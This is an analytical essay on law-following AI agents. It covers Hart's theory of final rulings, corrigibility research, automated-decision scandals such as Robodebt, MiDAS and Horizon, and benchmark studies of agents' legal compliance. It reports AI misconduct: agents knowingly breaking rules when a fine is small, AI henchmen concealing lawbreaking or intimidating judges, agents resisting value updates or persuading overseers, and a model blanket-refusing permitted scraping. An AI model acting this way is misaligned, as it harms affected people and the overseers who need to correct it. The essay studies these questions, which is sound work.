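Appeals have to stop at some court, and that court can be wrong too. H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), compares such a court to the scorer in a game. At first the players apply the scoring rule themselves, but then they appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final. In one sense the score is now whatever the scorer says it is, because the players' own counts no longer affect the result. But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If he is drunk and records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts even though the ruling is wrong.

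Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the scorer decides, so the scorer cannot make a mistake. An ordinary game can survive a few bad rulings, but if the scorer makes them constantly and the players accept them, the game has become scorer's discretion. Hart thinks the same is true of courts. A supreme court's wrong decision stands until the legislature changes the law, yet the court was still bound by a standard that it failed to apply. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner, 2011) explains a related distinction drawn by Ronald Dworkin, one of Hart's best-known critics. An official may have discretion in the sense that nobody can review his decision, or in the stronger sense that no standard set by the relevant authority binds him.

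A final ruling gives an AI agent something definite to follow but doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If the highest court wrongly allows repainting charges, an agent can apply the law correctly, and every tenant it charges still loses money because of the court's mistake. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge might be able to change how all law-following agents interpret a rule. They suggest that panels of judges chosen at random from around the country could hear such disputes instead, much as three-judge panels already hear certain election cases. If each judge independently had a one in ten chance of getting a question wrong, the majority of a three-judge panel would get it wrong about 2.8 per cent of the time. Judges who trained at the same schools and read the same briefs are not fully independent, so the real improvement would be smaller.

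### Whether ethics has anything similar

O'Keefe and colleagues claim that law has the advantage of established procedures for settling disputes authoritatively. They write that ethics "contains no such system", which seems right about ethics in general. Churches and professional bodies issue moral rulings, but people who reject their authority need not accept them, and few people think a committee can make a cruel act right by voting for it.

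If an AI agent with moral constraints has a slightly wrong idea of fairness, however, its developer can rewrite the specification, retrain the agent or withdraw it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that regularly revising an incomplete target can, under some conditions, keep it useful. The developer is in a similar position to Hart's scorer. It can be wrong about fairness, but it still decides which version of the agent people use.

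A developer can also correct an agent without waiting for anyone to sue, and it may be able to update every copy within days. A court's order binds the parties to the case, and it changes other agents only if they or their developers follow the precedent.

A tenant can take a case to court without permission from the landlord or the developer of the landlord's AI agent. A developer that sells agents to landlords has less incentive to act on a tenant's complaint than a court, which does not depend on those sales. The court also normally has to give reasons that a higher court can examine. But these are benefits of having an independent body to complain to, and such a body could apply moral standards too. A company could let outsiders challenge its agent's moral judgments before an independent panel and promise to carry out the panel's decisions. The main weakness would be that the company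 could abolish the panel when it became inconvenient, which is much harder to do to a court.

### Agents that help people correct them

Alignment researchers call an AI agent corrigible if it allows the people in charge to correct it or switch it off. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2017 that a corrigible agent does not need to share human values exactly. Even with a rough model of what people want, it can predict that they want it to stop when they press the off button and don't want it to lie. A roughly corrigible agent would also try to help its overseers find its remaining faults, including faults in its corrigibility. Researchers call this a broad basin of attraction, because an agent that starts near the target moves closer to it.

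*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes that an AI system's overriding objective should be to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it. Potham and Harms think current approaches struggle with the complexity of human values, so their plan is an alternative to getting those values right at the start. Defenders of law-following AI might make the same kind of claim about law, that an approximate target is good enough because later correction will deal with the rest.

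Jeremy Gillen disputes the comparison with a basin in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. Gillen argues that the original version of corrigibility lets engineers keep improving an agent's other properties, but nothing draws corrigibility itself towards the right form. Suppose an agent accepts corrections from its overseers but has a slightly wrong idea of who they are. The real overseers can correct its mistakes about tenancy law only if its idea of an overseer includes them. Gillen notes that Christiano has a different design in mind, in which the agent mainly wants its principal to approve of what it does. Such an agent has a reason to find out what its principal would object to, but it still has to identify the principal correctly.

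Another obstacle is that many partly learned goals give an agent a reason to avoid further changes to them. An agent that wants to maximise rent, for example, will expect to collect less after its developer teaches it to respect deposit rules. *Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a way to turn nearly any goal into one that accepts updates, using the agent's predictions of how much reward it would get if it could prevent updates without giving anything up. An agent that ranks its actions by those predictions should gain nothing by actually resisting a change.

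Even a perfectly corrigible agent is only as good as the corrections it receives. The forum post *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* points out that powerful AI could distort its overseers' values, for instance through messages designed to persuade them. Calling a corrigible agent safe therefore seems to assume that the overseers' values will recover. If they do, that also helps other approaches, such as teaching an AI system values directly. Courts can likewise correct agents well only if the courts tend to recover from their own errors and agents do not gradually persuade judges to adopt the agents' mistakes.

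### What has to go right

A court can correct an agent's mistake only if somebody notices it and someone with a right to sue brings a claim. The harm has to be reversible, or at least something money can compensate for. The defendant has to be able to pay and must not be immune. The agent must not have manipulated the court, the ruling has to arrive in time to help, and the agent has to obey it.

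An agent's error can be easy to stop and still cause a permanent loss for most of the people it has already harmed. Suppose an agent wrongly charges 100 tenants, half of them notice, and a fifth of those bring a claim. The first successful claim may end the practice. But if eight of the ten claimants win and collect their money, the other 92 tenants are still out of pocket unless the landlord repays them voluntarily.

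O'Keefe and colleagues have similar doubts about relying on penalties and lawsuits after the event. It may be hard to detect what an agent did or to prove that it caused the harm. Companies may have no assets a claimant can reach, and governments and their officials are often immune. An AI henchman could also hide its lawbreaking even from its principal, work with erasable memory, fabricate evidence or intimidate judges. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that it would be unwise to rely mainly on such remedies where the risks are high, and they want governments to test agents before deploying them in those settings.

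Some of these obstacles are smaller when the agent makes an honest mistake. An agent that is trying to comply has no motive to destroy the photographs or frighten the judge, so it should leave better evidence than a henchman would. But a bankrupt landlord still can't pay damages, and a government's immunity still applies.

Honesty doesn't make a tribunal faster either. If 60,000 tenants leave a company's properties each year, the company will process 40,000 departures during an eight-month case. Other harms are over much sooner. The prisoner whose warden withholds his medicine seeks a temporary restraining order, but his lawyer can't call him back until the next day, which is too late to save his eyesight. Damages would compensate him but would not restore his sight.

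Most of these requirements also apply when a developer corrects an agent's values. The developer has to notice the fault and act in time, and the agent has to accept the change. The correction can't undo harm such as lost eyesight. The developer can act without a claimant who has a right to sue, but a victim usually can't make the developer pay for a purely moral wrong.

### Mistakes about whose orders count

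Whether the agent obeys a ruling depends partly on what it believes about courts. Hart called rules about what people must do, such as the deposit rule, primary rules. Secondary rules, such as the rule that a housing tribunal may decide disputes about deposits, are about how to recognise, change and apply other rules.

If the agent misreads the deposit rule, the tribunal can order it to repay the tenant, and an agent that is trying to comply will do so. But if it wrongly concludes that the tribunal has no authority over its principal, it will treat the order as an opinion and have the same reason to ignore the next one. If it also fails to recognise the legislature's authority, a new statute won't correct the mistake either. Neither Hart nor O'Keefe and colleagues draw this conclusion about AI agents, but it follows from what secondary rules do. A mistake about a secondary rule can disable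 the means of correction, which a mistake about an ordinary rule leaves in place. Gillen's objection to the basin of attraction has much the same structure, because corrections can change everything about the agent except its willingness to accept them.

An agent can also accept orders from people who have no legal authority. If a landlord's AI agent accepts a forged tribunal order as genuine, a fraudster can make it release every deposit the landlord holds.

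Some questions about authority have no settled answer. Kolt and colleagues ask who should determine which country's law governs an agent, and list legislators, courts, developers and users as candidates. If users decide, a landlord could tell her agent to apply the law of a country with no deposit rules, and the agent might then disregard the local tribunal. A harder case involves the American president, who can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress could require government agents to refuse to follow some of these interpretations. If an agent wrongly gave one of them priority over a court's judgment, the court could no longer correct the agent on that question, and perhaps on many others.

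Some mistakes about secondary rules are less serious. If the agent sends a dispute to the wrong tribunal, a higher court that the agent does recognise can redirect the dispute. Hart similarly argues that courts can settle doubts about even the most basic legal rules, as long as most of those rules are not in doubt at the same time. People can also correct an agent without its agreement. The bank can reverse a payment, the landlord can cancel the agent's access to her accounts, and the developer can switch the agent off. These methods work on a letting agent, but not on an agent that people can no longer restrain.

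Hart's rule of recognition, the ultimate secondary rule that determines what counts as law in a given system, is also difficult to write down for a machine. According to Gardner, in *Hart, H.L.A. (1907-92)*, Hart held that this rule is always customary and never legislated, and that officials gradually and accidentally develop it while thinking they are only applying it. On this account, if AI agents took over much of the work of officials and all made the same mistake about which court has final authority, that mistake might slowly become the practice and then the law. However, Hart's theory is about people who accept rules as standards, and it is unclear whether machines' conduct would count.

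An approximate grasp of tenancy law is therefore good enough only if the agent knows very accurately who may correct it. Likewise, an agent with moral constraints has to know whose objections should change its behaviour. This is far less to get right than all of law or morality, so designers can give it special attention. For instance, they could provide a secure way to verify court orders and tell the agent to stop and ask a person when two authorities disagree. Stopping does little harm when the dispute is about a deposit. But an agent that manages a hospital's drug supply can't stop while judges argue, so its designers would have to decide in advance whose orders it follows in the meantime.

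## Automated legal errors that courts had to undo

Courts have already had to correct automated mistakes on a large scale. Public bodies in Australia, Michigan and Britain relied on software to decide or prove that people owed money or had committed fraud or theft, and the results were wrong for thousands of them. People chose the rules and programmers wrote them into the software, so none of these systems was an AI agent that read statutes and tried to comply with them. But the aftermath is good evidence of how legal correction works when one mistake affects many people.

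### Robodebt's averaging rule

Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used an automated system, nicknamed Robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the judgment that approved the first class action settlement, explains how it worked. The system took a person's income from tax office records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of a longer period, and compared the result with what she had reported at the time. If the figures differed, she got a letter asking her to confirm or update her income. If she didn't reply with enough evidence, the system treated the average as correct and raised a debt.

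Suppose a woman earns 13,000 dollars in the first half of a year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging her income over the year assigns 500 dollars to every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of income above 100 dollars (an invented rate), the system calculates that she was overpaid 200 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights and owes 2,600 dollars. The fortnights when she earned more than the average cannot offset this, because she claimed nothing then.

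The rule was unlawful because a person owed a debt only if she had received money she wasn't entitled to, and her entitlement depended on her actual fortnightly income. An average shows what she earned in a particular fortnight only if her wages were steady. In 2021, the court declared that a decision based on averaged tax data was not valid without other evidence of a steady income. Some people who received these demands had been overpaid, but an average could not prove it.

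Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people, and had collected about 751 million from 381,000 of them.

### Five years of warnings

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the Robodebt scheme in 2023. According to its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officials had previously used mismatches in the data only as a reason to look at a file. They reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details. Robodebt began with 866,857 possible overpayments and left recipients to disprove them. Some had to account for wages from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

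Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, and a briefing in February 2015 told ministers that the plan needed a change in the law. The proposal sent to cabinet soon afterwards said it needed no legislation. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of calculating payments would stay the same.

In pilots during 2015, only about 40 per cent of the people contacted responded, so officials could have expected averaging to decide most cases. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 per cent of everyone in the online scheme. Newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts, and the country's main council of welfare charities had written to the minister explaining what was wrong with the method. The Royal Commission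 concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point. According to the Australian Government's response to the commission, the department carried out 220,439 reviews under the original version of the online scheme and 928,751 under the versions that followed, so about four fifths came after the problems were widely known.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government bodies, examined the scheme's legality in 2017. The social services department gave him a new internal legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case. He decided not to question the legal basis in his report, and ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

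Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions by the end of May 2017. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister recalls that Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of his five such rulings on 8 March 2017. The department could have appealed or changed its method, but it complied with each decision only in the case concerned and kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients had little chance of finding out about them.

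An outside law firm, Clayton Utz, also concluded in a draft opinion in August 2018 that the method was not permissible. Officials neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it. When a recipient, Masterton, took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, they recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case without a ruling. In September, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averages alone could not establish a debt. The government announced on 19 November that it would stop relying on averages alone. On 27 November, it agreed to a court declaration that the debt in a second case, *Amato v The Commonwealth of Australia*, was invalid.

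### Refunds and later compensation

The government repaid the money fairly quickly once it accepted that it was wrong. It began sending refunds in July 2020, and by the time it settled the class action in November it had returned 707.9 million dollars, or 94 per cent of what it had collected. It could identify whom to repay from the same departmental records it had used to make the demands.

Compensation for everything else has taken much longer. The 2021 settlement added 112 million dollars, including legal costs, mainly to compensate people for the time they had gone without their money. Murphy saw little evidence then that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission later uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants had not seen. These supported a new claim for misfeasance in public office, which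 requires that an official knew the conduct was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

In June 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) set aside the earlier settlement orders and approved a new agreement under which the government will pay up to 548.5 million dollars more. Eligible people can take a fixed payment of 1,000 or 1,750 dollars or ask for an individual assessment, which caps compensation for psychiatric illness at 50,000 dollars. The last payments should arrive by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. The agreement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. No court has tried the misfeasance claim, but Beach thought it was strong, especially for the period after the start of 2017.

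Robodebt may have begun partly as an error of legal judgment, but officials kept it going after repeated warnings, which looks more like indifference to the law. The documents that help distinguish error from indifference took eight years to become public.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared benefit claims with employers' records and sent claimants a short questionnaire when the two differed. The questionnaire often went to an online account that the claimant no longer checked, and if he didn't answer within ten days, the system could record fraud. Fraud under the state's unemployment law required an intentional false statement or concealment, so MiDAS in effect treated silence as proof of intent. The law allowed for honest mistakes, but this didn't help people who never got a chance to explain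 theirs. The agency could demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and it seized wages and tax refunds. Claimants in a federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, alleged that the system also spread earnings evenly across weeks, much as Robodebt did.

The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015, after claimants sued, and finished reviewing its fraud findings in 2017. Of the 40,195 that the software had made alone, 85 per cent were wrong. The better-known figure of 93 per cent comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 findings. Staff were involved in another 22,589 findings, and 44 per cent of those were wrong. The agency refunded about 21 million US dollars. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed victims to seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process.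 The state then settled for 20 million dollars.

### The Post Office and the presumption about computers

The British Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran many of its branches, and their contracts generally made them responsible for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded payment and often prosecuted. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office itself brought roughly 700 of these prosecutions.

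A change in the rules of evidence made such convictions easier. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who relied on computer records in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999, after the Law Commission criticised it as impractical. The courts went back to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A subpostmaster therefore had to find signs of a fault in the system, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the technical records. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for more of these records before her trial in 2010. The jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant.

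In December 2019, the High Court ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that Horizon had contained faults that could create false shortfalls. The 555 claimants had just settled for £57.75 million, about £46 million of which went to legal and funding costs. In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*. In May 2024, a few months after a television drama about the scandal, Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute without examining each case. Ministers accepted that this might clear some guilty people. The public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

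| System | People affected | Measured error rate | Time from first harm to correction | Repaid | Not repairable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 433,000 | All debts based only on averages were invalid; the share of people who owed nothing is unknown | 4 years and 4 months to the *Amato* declaration | Refunds of about A$751 million; A$112 million and up to A$548.5 million more in settlements | Deaths, illness and years of distress |
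| MiDAS | About 40,000 | 85% of fully automated findings; 44% where staff took part | About 2 years until the agency stopped; almost 9 until the ruling on damages | Refunds of about US$21 million; a settlement of US$20 million | Bankruptcies and other effects of lost income |
| Horizon | More than 900 convicted; thousands more paid false shortfalls | Not measured | Almost 20 years to the High Court ruling | About £1 billion by June 2025 | Prison terms, lost livelihoods and deaths |

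### How often ordinary courts convict the innocent

Courts make serious mistakes without software too. Samuel Gross and colleagues estimated in 2014 that at least 4.1 per cent of people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent. Of the 7,482 people in their study, who were sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004, 117 (1.6 per cent) had been exonerated by the end of 2004. The exoneration rate understates the share who were innocent because lawyers and courts look hardest at the cases of prisoners who face execution. More than a third of the group had left death row but stayed in prison, usually for life, which made them much less likely to be exonerated.

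Gross and colleagues corrected for this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients drop out of a study. Suppose 1,000 people enter death row, 20 are exonerated in the first ten years, and 500 of the rest then have their sentences reduced to life. If 10 of the remaining 480 are exonerated in the next ten years, the simple count is 30 out of 1,000, or 3 per cent. But the 500 who left were no longer getting the same scrutiny. Survival analysis multiplies the chance of not being exonerated in the first period (98 per cent) by the chance in the second (470 out of 480, or 97.9 per cent). The result is about 96 per cent, so the estimated exoneration rate is about 4 per cent. From the real data, Gross and colleagues calculated that 4.1 per cent would have been exonerated if everyone had remained under threat of execution for 21 years. They considered this a conservative estimate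 of the share who were innocent, since some innocent people would still not have been exonerated.

Capital murder trials are unusual, so this is not an error rate for courts in general. It is still far below the comparable figure for MiDAS, where 85 per cent of adverse findings were wrong. But American courts had found fewer than half of the mistakes the estimate implies. Exoneration depends heavily on somebody continuing to investigate, and lawyers often stop once a prisoner no longer faces execution.

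### One mistake in every copy

Suppose 1,000 benefit offices each deal with 433 people, and each office has an independent 2 per cent chance of misreading the income rule. On average, 20 offices get it wrong and 8,660 people receive false demands. If one system with the same 2 per cent chance of error replaces all the offices, the average number of false demands is still 8,660, but the actual number will be either zero or 433,000.

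Using a single system also removes one way of noticing the error. When 20 offices follow one rule and 980 follow another, a charity, an auditor or a claimant who moves house may spot the difference. If one program handles every case, its results are consistent even when they are all wrong. Copies of an AI agent that run on one model could have the same problem if they all misread a statute in the same way.

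Victims do not find it easier to object when an error affects many people, either. By May 2017 the tribunal had made 29 decisions against averaging, roughly one for every 3,400 people who had averaged debts that January. Each decision helped only the person who had appealed, and the department dropped Masterton's debt to try to avoid a judgment that would have helped the others. Even the latest settlement requires people to register, and about 116,000 had done so by March 2026, although the government had made unlawful demands on 433,000.

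In Britain, the Post Office's helpline told some subpostmasters that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. Those who believed this had less reason to suspect the software, and some pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft. Because the law presumed that computers worked properly, each court could then treat Horizon as reliable without hearing about the other cases. Michigan's figures suggest that involving a person helps but is not enough, though staff may have handled a different mix of cases from the software.

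The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that government bodies that automate decisions explain the automation in plain language, offer a clear way to seek review, and release the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can check them. It also asked the government to consider having a body audit such systems, and called for important first-level tribunal decisions on social security to be published. An AI agent that follows case law would need those decisions published as much as a claimant would, because it can't learn from unpublished rulings.

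The Australian public and welfare charities saw that Robodebt was unfair almost three years before the court's declaration in *Amato*. This is some evidence that people can notice a moral error at least as fast as a legal one. But the government resisted complaints about unfairness for years, and gave way when its own lawyers said it would lose in court.

### One ruling for every agent

A single ruling can also correct a shared mistake everywhere at once. *Amato* concerned one woman's debt, but the government's concession in the case led to refunds for 381,000 people. If 1,000 offices had each misread the law differently, claimants might have needed many separate cases to correct the errors. A developer can likewise follow a judgment by updating every copy of an AI agent. Robodebt's operators could have changed their system for everyone in 2017, when the tribunal was ruling against them,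 but they did not.

The same mechanism would spread a court's own mistakes. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that one district judge could change the law for every law-following agent, even if all judges act in good faith. The agents would all adopt that judge's legal philosophy, however unusual, and a wrong ruling could do more harm than it would in a decentralised system. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect pressure on the courts to grow as agents do more important work. If a judge had wrongly approved averaging in 2016, a law-following agent would have had good reason to keep sending the letters.

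The randomly drawn panels they suggest would also make it harder to shop for a favourable judge. Suppose 5 per cent of judges would accept a mistaken reading that suits landlords. A landlords' association that can choose where to sue may be able to find one of them, but the chance that at least two judges on a random panel of three would accept the reading is about 0.7 per cent. Congress used panels in election cases because those decisions need unusual public acceptance, and the same reason would probably apply to a ruling that binds millions of agents.

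A panel makes a wrong ruling less likely, but it does not reduce the number of agents that follow one. To limit that number, a legal system could apply a new ruling in one region first, as American district courts often do in effect, and extend it after an appeal court has reviewed it. When the new ruling corrects a mistake, this would leave many people in other regions exposed to the mistake for longer. A delay would make sense for a new and disputed reading of the law, but there was little reason to wait after 29 tribunal decisions against averaging.

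## What tests and incidents show about current AI agents

Robodebt applied an income rule that officials had chosen. An AI agent built on a language model interprets rules itself, so it may misunderstand a rule, fail to look it up, or understand it and break it anyway. Only misunderstanding a rule while trying to comply is an error of legal judgment. Tests published in 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of how common each failure is.

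### How well models judge what is legal

Language models have become much better at legal questions. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-5 scores almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a leading collection of legal reasoning tasks. They also describe research in which models judged negligence much as human jurors do, giving more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost, although most legal scholars think cost should matter more.

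Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested GPT-4o as a judge in *Judge AI* (2025), using a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to American federal judges. The model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, whereas the judges had done roughly the reverse. In their *Silicon Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 decided a car accident case that depended on which state's law applied. It reached the legally correct result every time, while federal judges had done so 52 per cent of the time. Some versions of the case involved a flexible standard, so a judge who departed from the expected result was not necessarily wrong.

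These results suggest that a recent model can apply a rule very consistently when given the facts and the relevant law. But an AI letting agent has to find both for itself, and has to recognize, without being told, which of its tasks raise a legal question.

### The same question in different words

In 2024, American appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this use of language models in *Not Ready for the Bench* and found that changing a question's format, but not its substance, could lead a model to a completely different conclusion. The models' answers also agreed only weakly or moderately with those of ordinary people. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation? Don't Take Their Word for It*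 that a chatbot's answer is poor evidence of what words ordinarily mean.

For the landlord's agent, this instability could matter as much as average accuracy. A legal model might answer yes to both "Are faded walls damage?" and "Are faded walls ordinary wear?" Trying more wordings then raises the chance of a wrong approval, as comparing more plans does.

Moral rules and company policies have the same weakness. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) describes a conversation in which GPT-4 played an elevator controller bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. When told that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, GPT-4 locked a couple in the elevator for their own safety. Later in the story, it interpreted the same laws differently and let the couple out because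 further confinement might do more harm than good.

He and colleagues focus mainly on training methods in which one model judges another's answers against written principles. If the judging model sometimes takes "harm" to mean only physical injury and sometimes includes hurt feelings, the other model learns from inconsistent judgments. Courts limit such inconsistency through precedent, accepted methods of interpretation and appeals, and He and colleagues point out that these training methods have nothing comparable.

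Researchers tested two ways to reduce disagreement among AI models judging whether responses followed a set of rules, using 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations. One was to rewrite ambiguous rules, as a government agency might clarify a statute, and the other was to tell the models which method of interpretation to use. They measured disagreement by entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of judges who say yes. An even split gives 1 bit, a nine-to-one split about 0.47 and a unanimous verdict zero. Both methods significantly reduced disagreement. But judges that all misread a rule in the same way also have zero entropy, so the measure can't show whether the agreed reading is right.

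The remedies also work on rules that are not laws. A company could use them to clarify a moral code, which would reduce law's advantage in precision.

### Whether agents comply while they work

Kolt and colleagues distinguish how well a system performs legal tasks, which they call legal capability, from whether it complies with the law while doing something else. Most evaluations measure capability. One exception they list, *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), gave seven models 600 innocent requests from organisations in the European Union. The requests covered six areas of law, including data protection, competition and consumer protection, and a model could carry out each one lawfully or unlawfully. The researchers compared each model's commands to its software tools with a checklist based on EU legislation.

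The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully 55.3 per cent of the time, and the worst, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, 38.1 per cent. Larger models weren't reliably better, since the smallest of three Qwen models outperformed the other two. The figures are imprecise because the researchers expanded 60 handwritten requests into 600, which lowered the quality of the requests. In the worst-affected area, the models used the necessary tool in only about 30 per cent of trials, and the researchers discarded the rest.

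*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested eleven models on choosing images for websites, merchandise and investor presentations. Half of the 200 images were in the public domain, and half were similar-looking copyrighted stock photographs. An agent could tell them apart by reading the copyright notice in a file's metadata. Given a plain request, the best model picked a copyrighted image about 38 per cent of the time, and the worst about half the time, the rate expected from random choice.

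In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) told six agents to scrape, or automatically copy, the landing pages of 1,895 popular websites. Scraping 1,626 of these sites was against their terms of service or robots.txt, a file listing what automated visitors may access. On a plain request, five agents scraped nearly all of these 1,626 sites, and the sixth, xAI's Grok, respected 11 per cent of the prohibitions. Copying one page against a site's terms is often at most a minor breach of contract, so this is weak evidence of how the agents would treat a serious crime.

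In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models the job of a purchasing assistant in a company's chat system. The prompt mentioned a state environmental regulation on purchases over 1,000 dollars. The cheapest supplier with an environmental certificate charged 5,200 dollars, and the cheapest without one charged 2,800. Across all versions of the basic test, the models chose a certified supplier between 43.5 and 89.5 per cent of the time.

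Those averages overstate lawbreaking. In a third of the versions, the prompt said that using certified suppliers was not mandatory, and in another third it said only that a regulation covered such purchases. When the prompt said the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time.

| Test | Lawful choices at first | Change to the prompt | Lawful choices afterwards |
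|---|---|---|---|
| Lichkovski and colleagues, EU law | 38–55% | Added the relevant legislation | Almost unchanged in the one model tested |
| Hui and colleagues, copyright | 50–62% | Added a reminder to respect copyright | 75–90% |
| Imperial and colleagues, scraping | About 0–11% | Added the site's rules and a strong legal warning | 14–86% |
| Okamoto and colleagues, purchasing, rule worded as a command | 83–100% | Added a small, unlikely fine | 34–100% |

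People did not do especially well on the same tasks. In the copyright test, they chose a restricted image about 36 per cent of the time on a plain request. They almost never did so after a reminder, and no model did as well. In the scraping test, they respected 48.9 per cent of the prohibitions but also refused to scrape 38.9 per cent of the sites that allowed it. They were more cautious than the agents but only slightly better at telling the two kinds of site apart.

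### Misreading a rule and knowingly breaking it

Hui and colleagues examined the recorded reasoning behind 100 copyright violations by three models. In about 45 cases, the agent never opened the metadata. In about 25, it read the notice but used the image anyway, either because it assumed the user had the rights to everything in the project folder or because it had lost track of which images were restricted. In about 10, it recognised the legal risk but put the user's wishes first. The other 20 were mixed, and in some of them the agent's reasoning referred to a file that did not exist.

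The assumption about the project folder comes closest to an error of legal judgment, though it is partly a mistake of fact. Such errors account for at most about a quarter of the violations, and nearly half of the violations involved no judgment about the law. The sample is small and covers only one kind of task, but it suggests that the argument for tolerating approximate legal knowledge applies to a minority of these agents' failures.

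The scraping results seem to support the argument only in part. Imperial and colleagues sampled 1,260 violations and found a stated reason in 535 of them. In about 70 per cent of those, the agent had found no prohibition in robots.txt and disregarded the terms of service. In another 18.5 per cent, it had misread the terms as allowing scraping. Imperial and colleagues attribute the violations more to poor legal interpretation than to a rejection of the rules. But these two explanations cover only about 37 per cent of the full sample, because in most cases the agent gave no reason.

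It also matters whether an agent's mistakes go both ways. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scraped most of the prohibited sites but wrongly refused fewer than 6 per cent of the permitted ones. If a letting agent's mistakes favoured the landlord that consistently, a tribunal might suspect that it was an AI henchman. But GPT-5.2's pattern could be innocent. Of the 1,626 prohibited sites, 1,024 banned scraping only in their terms, so an agent that mistook robots.txt for the whole policy would nearly always err towards scraping.

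Misunderstanding is much less likely to explain the violations in the purchasing test. In 96 per cent of the 6,743 choices that Okamoto and colleagues classified as violations, the model mentioned the regulation, usually to explain why it was recommending an uncertified supplier. Some of these choices were lawful because some versions of the test worded the regulation as optional. The clearest evidence of cost-benefit reasoning comes from versions that worded it as a clear command, where mentioning an unlikely fine of 2,400 dollars cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100 to 34 per cent.

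The fine equalled the price difference between the cheapest certified and uncertified suppliers, so breaking the rule saved money on average unless an audit was certain. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centres where more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. Five models still complied every time, so the calculation is not inevitable. But an agent has not misjudged the law if it stops obeying a clear rule when it learns that the penalty is small.

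High compliance can also have little to do with legal judgment. When Imperial and colleagues told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to ignore a site's terms, it refused to scrape 99.7 per cent of the prohibited sites and 98.5 per cent of the permitted ones. The instruction itself seems to have triggered a blanket refusal, which would look like nearly perfect obedience to the law if a designer checked only the prohibited sites.

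### How far reminders and objections help

A legal mistake is easier to recover from if the agent changes its conduct when someone shows it the rule. In the scraping test, giving agents links to the rules helped little. GPT-5.2 opened the terms of service on 82.8 per cent of the prohibited sites but complied on only 14.2 per cent. When the researchers pasted the text into the prompt, it complied on 73.9 per cent. Claude's compliance rose from 41.5 per cent with links to 83.6 per cent with the text, while Qwen3 Max's stayed at 2.9 per cent.

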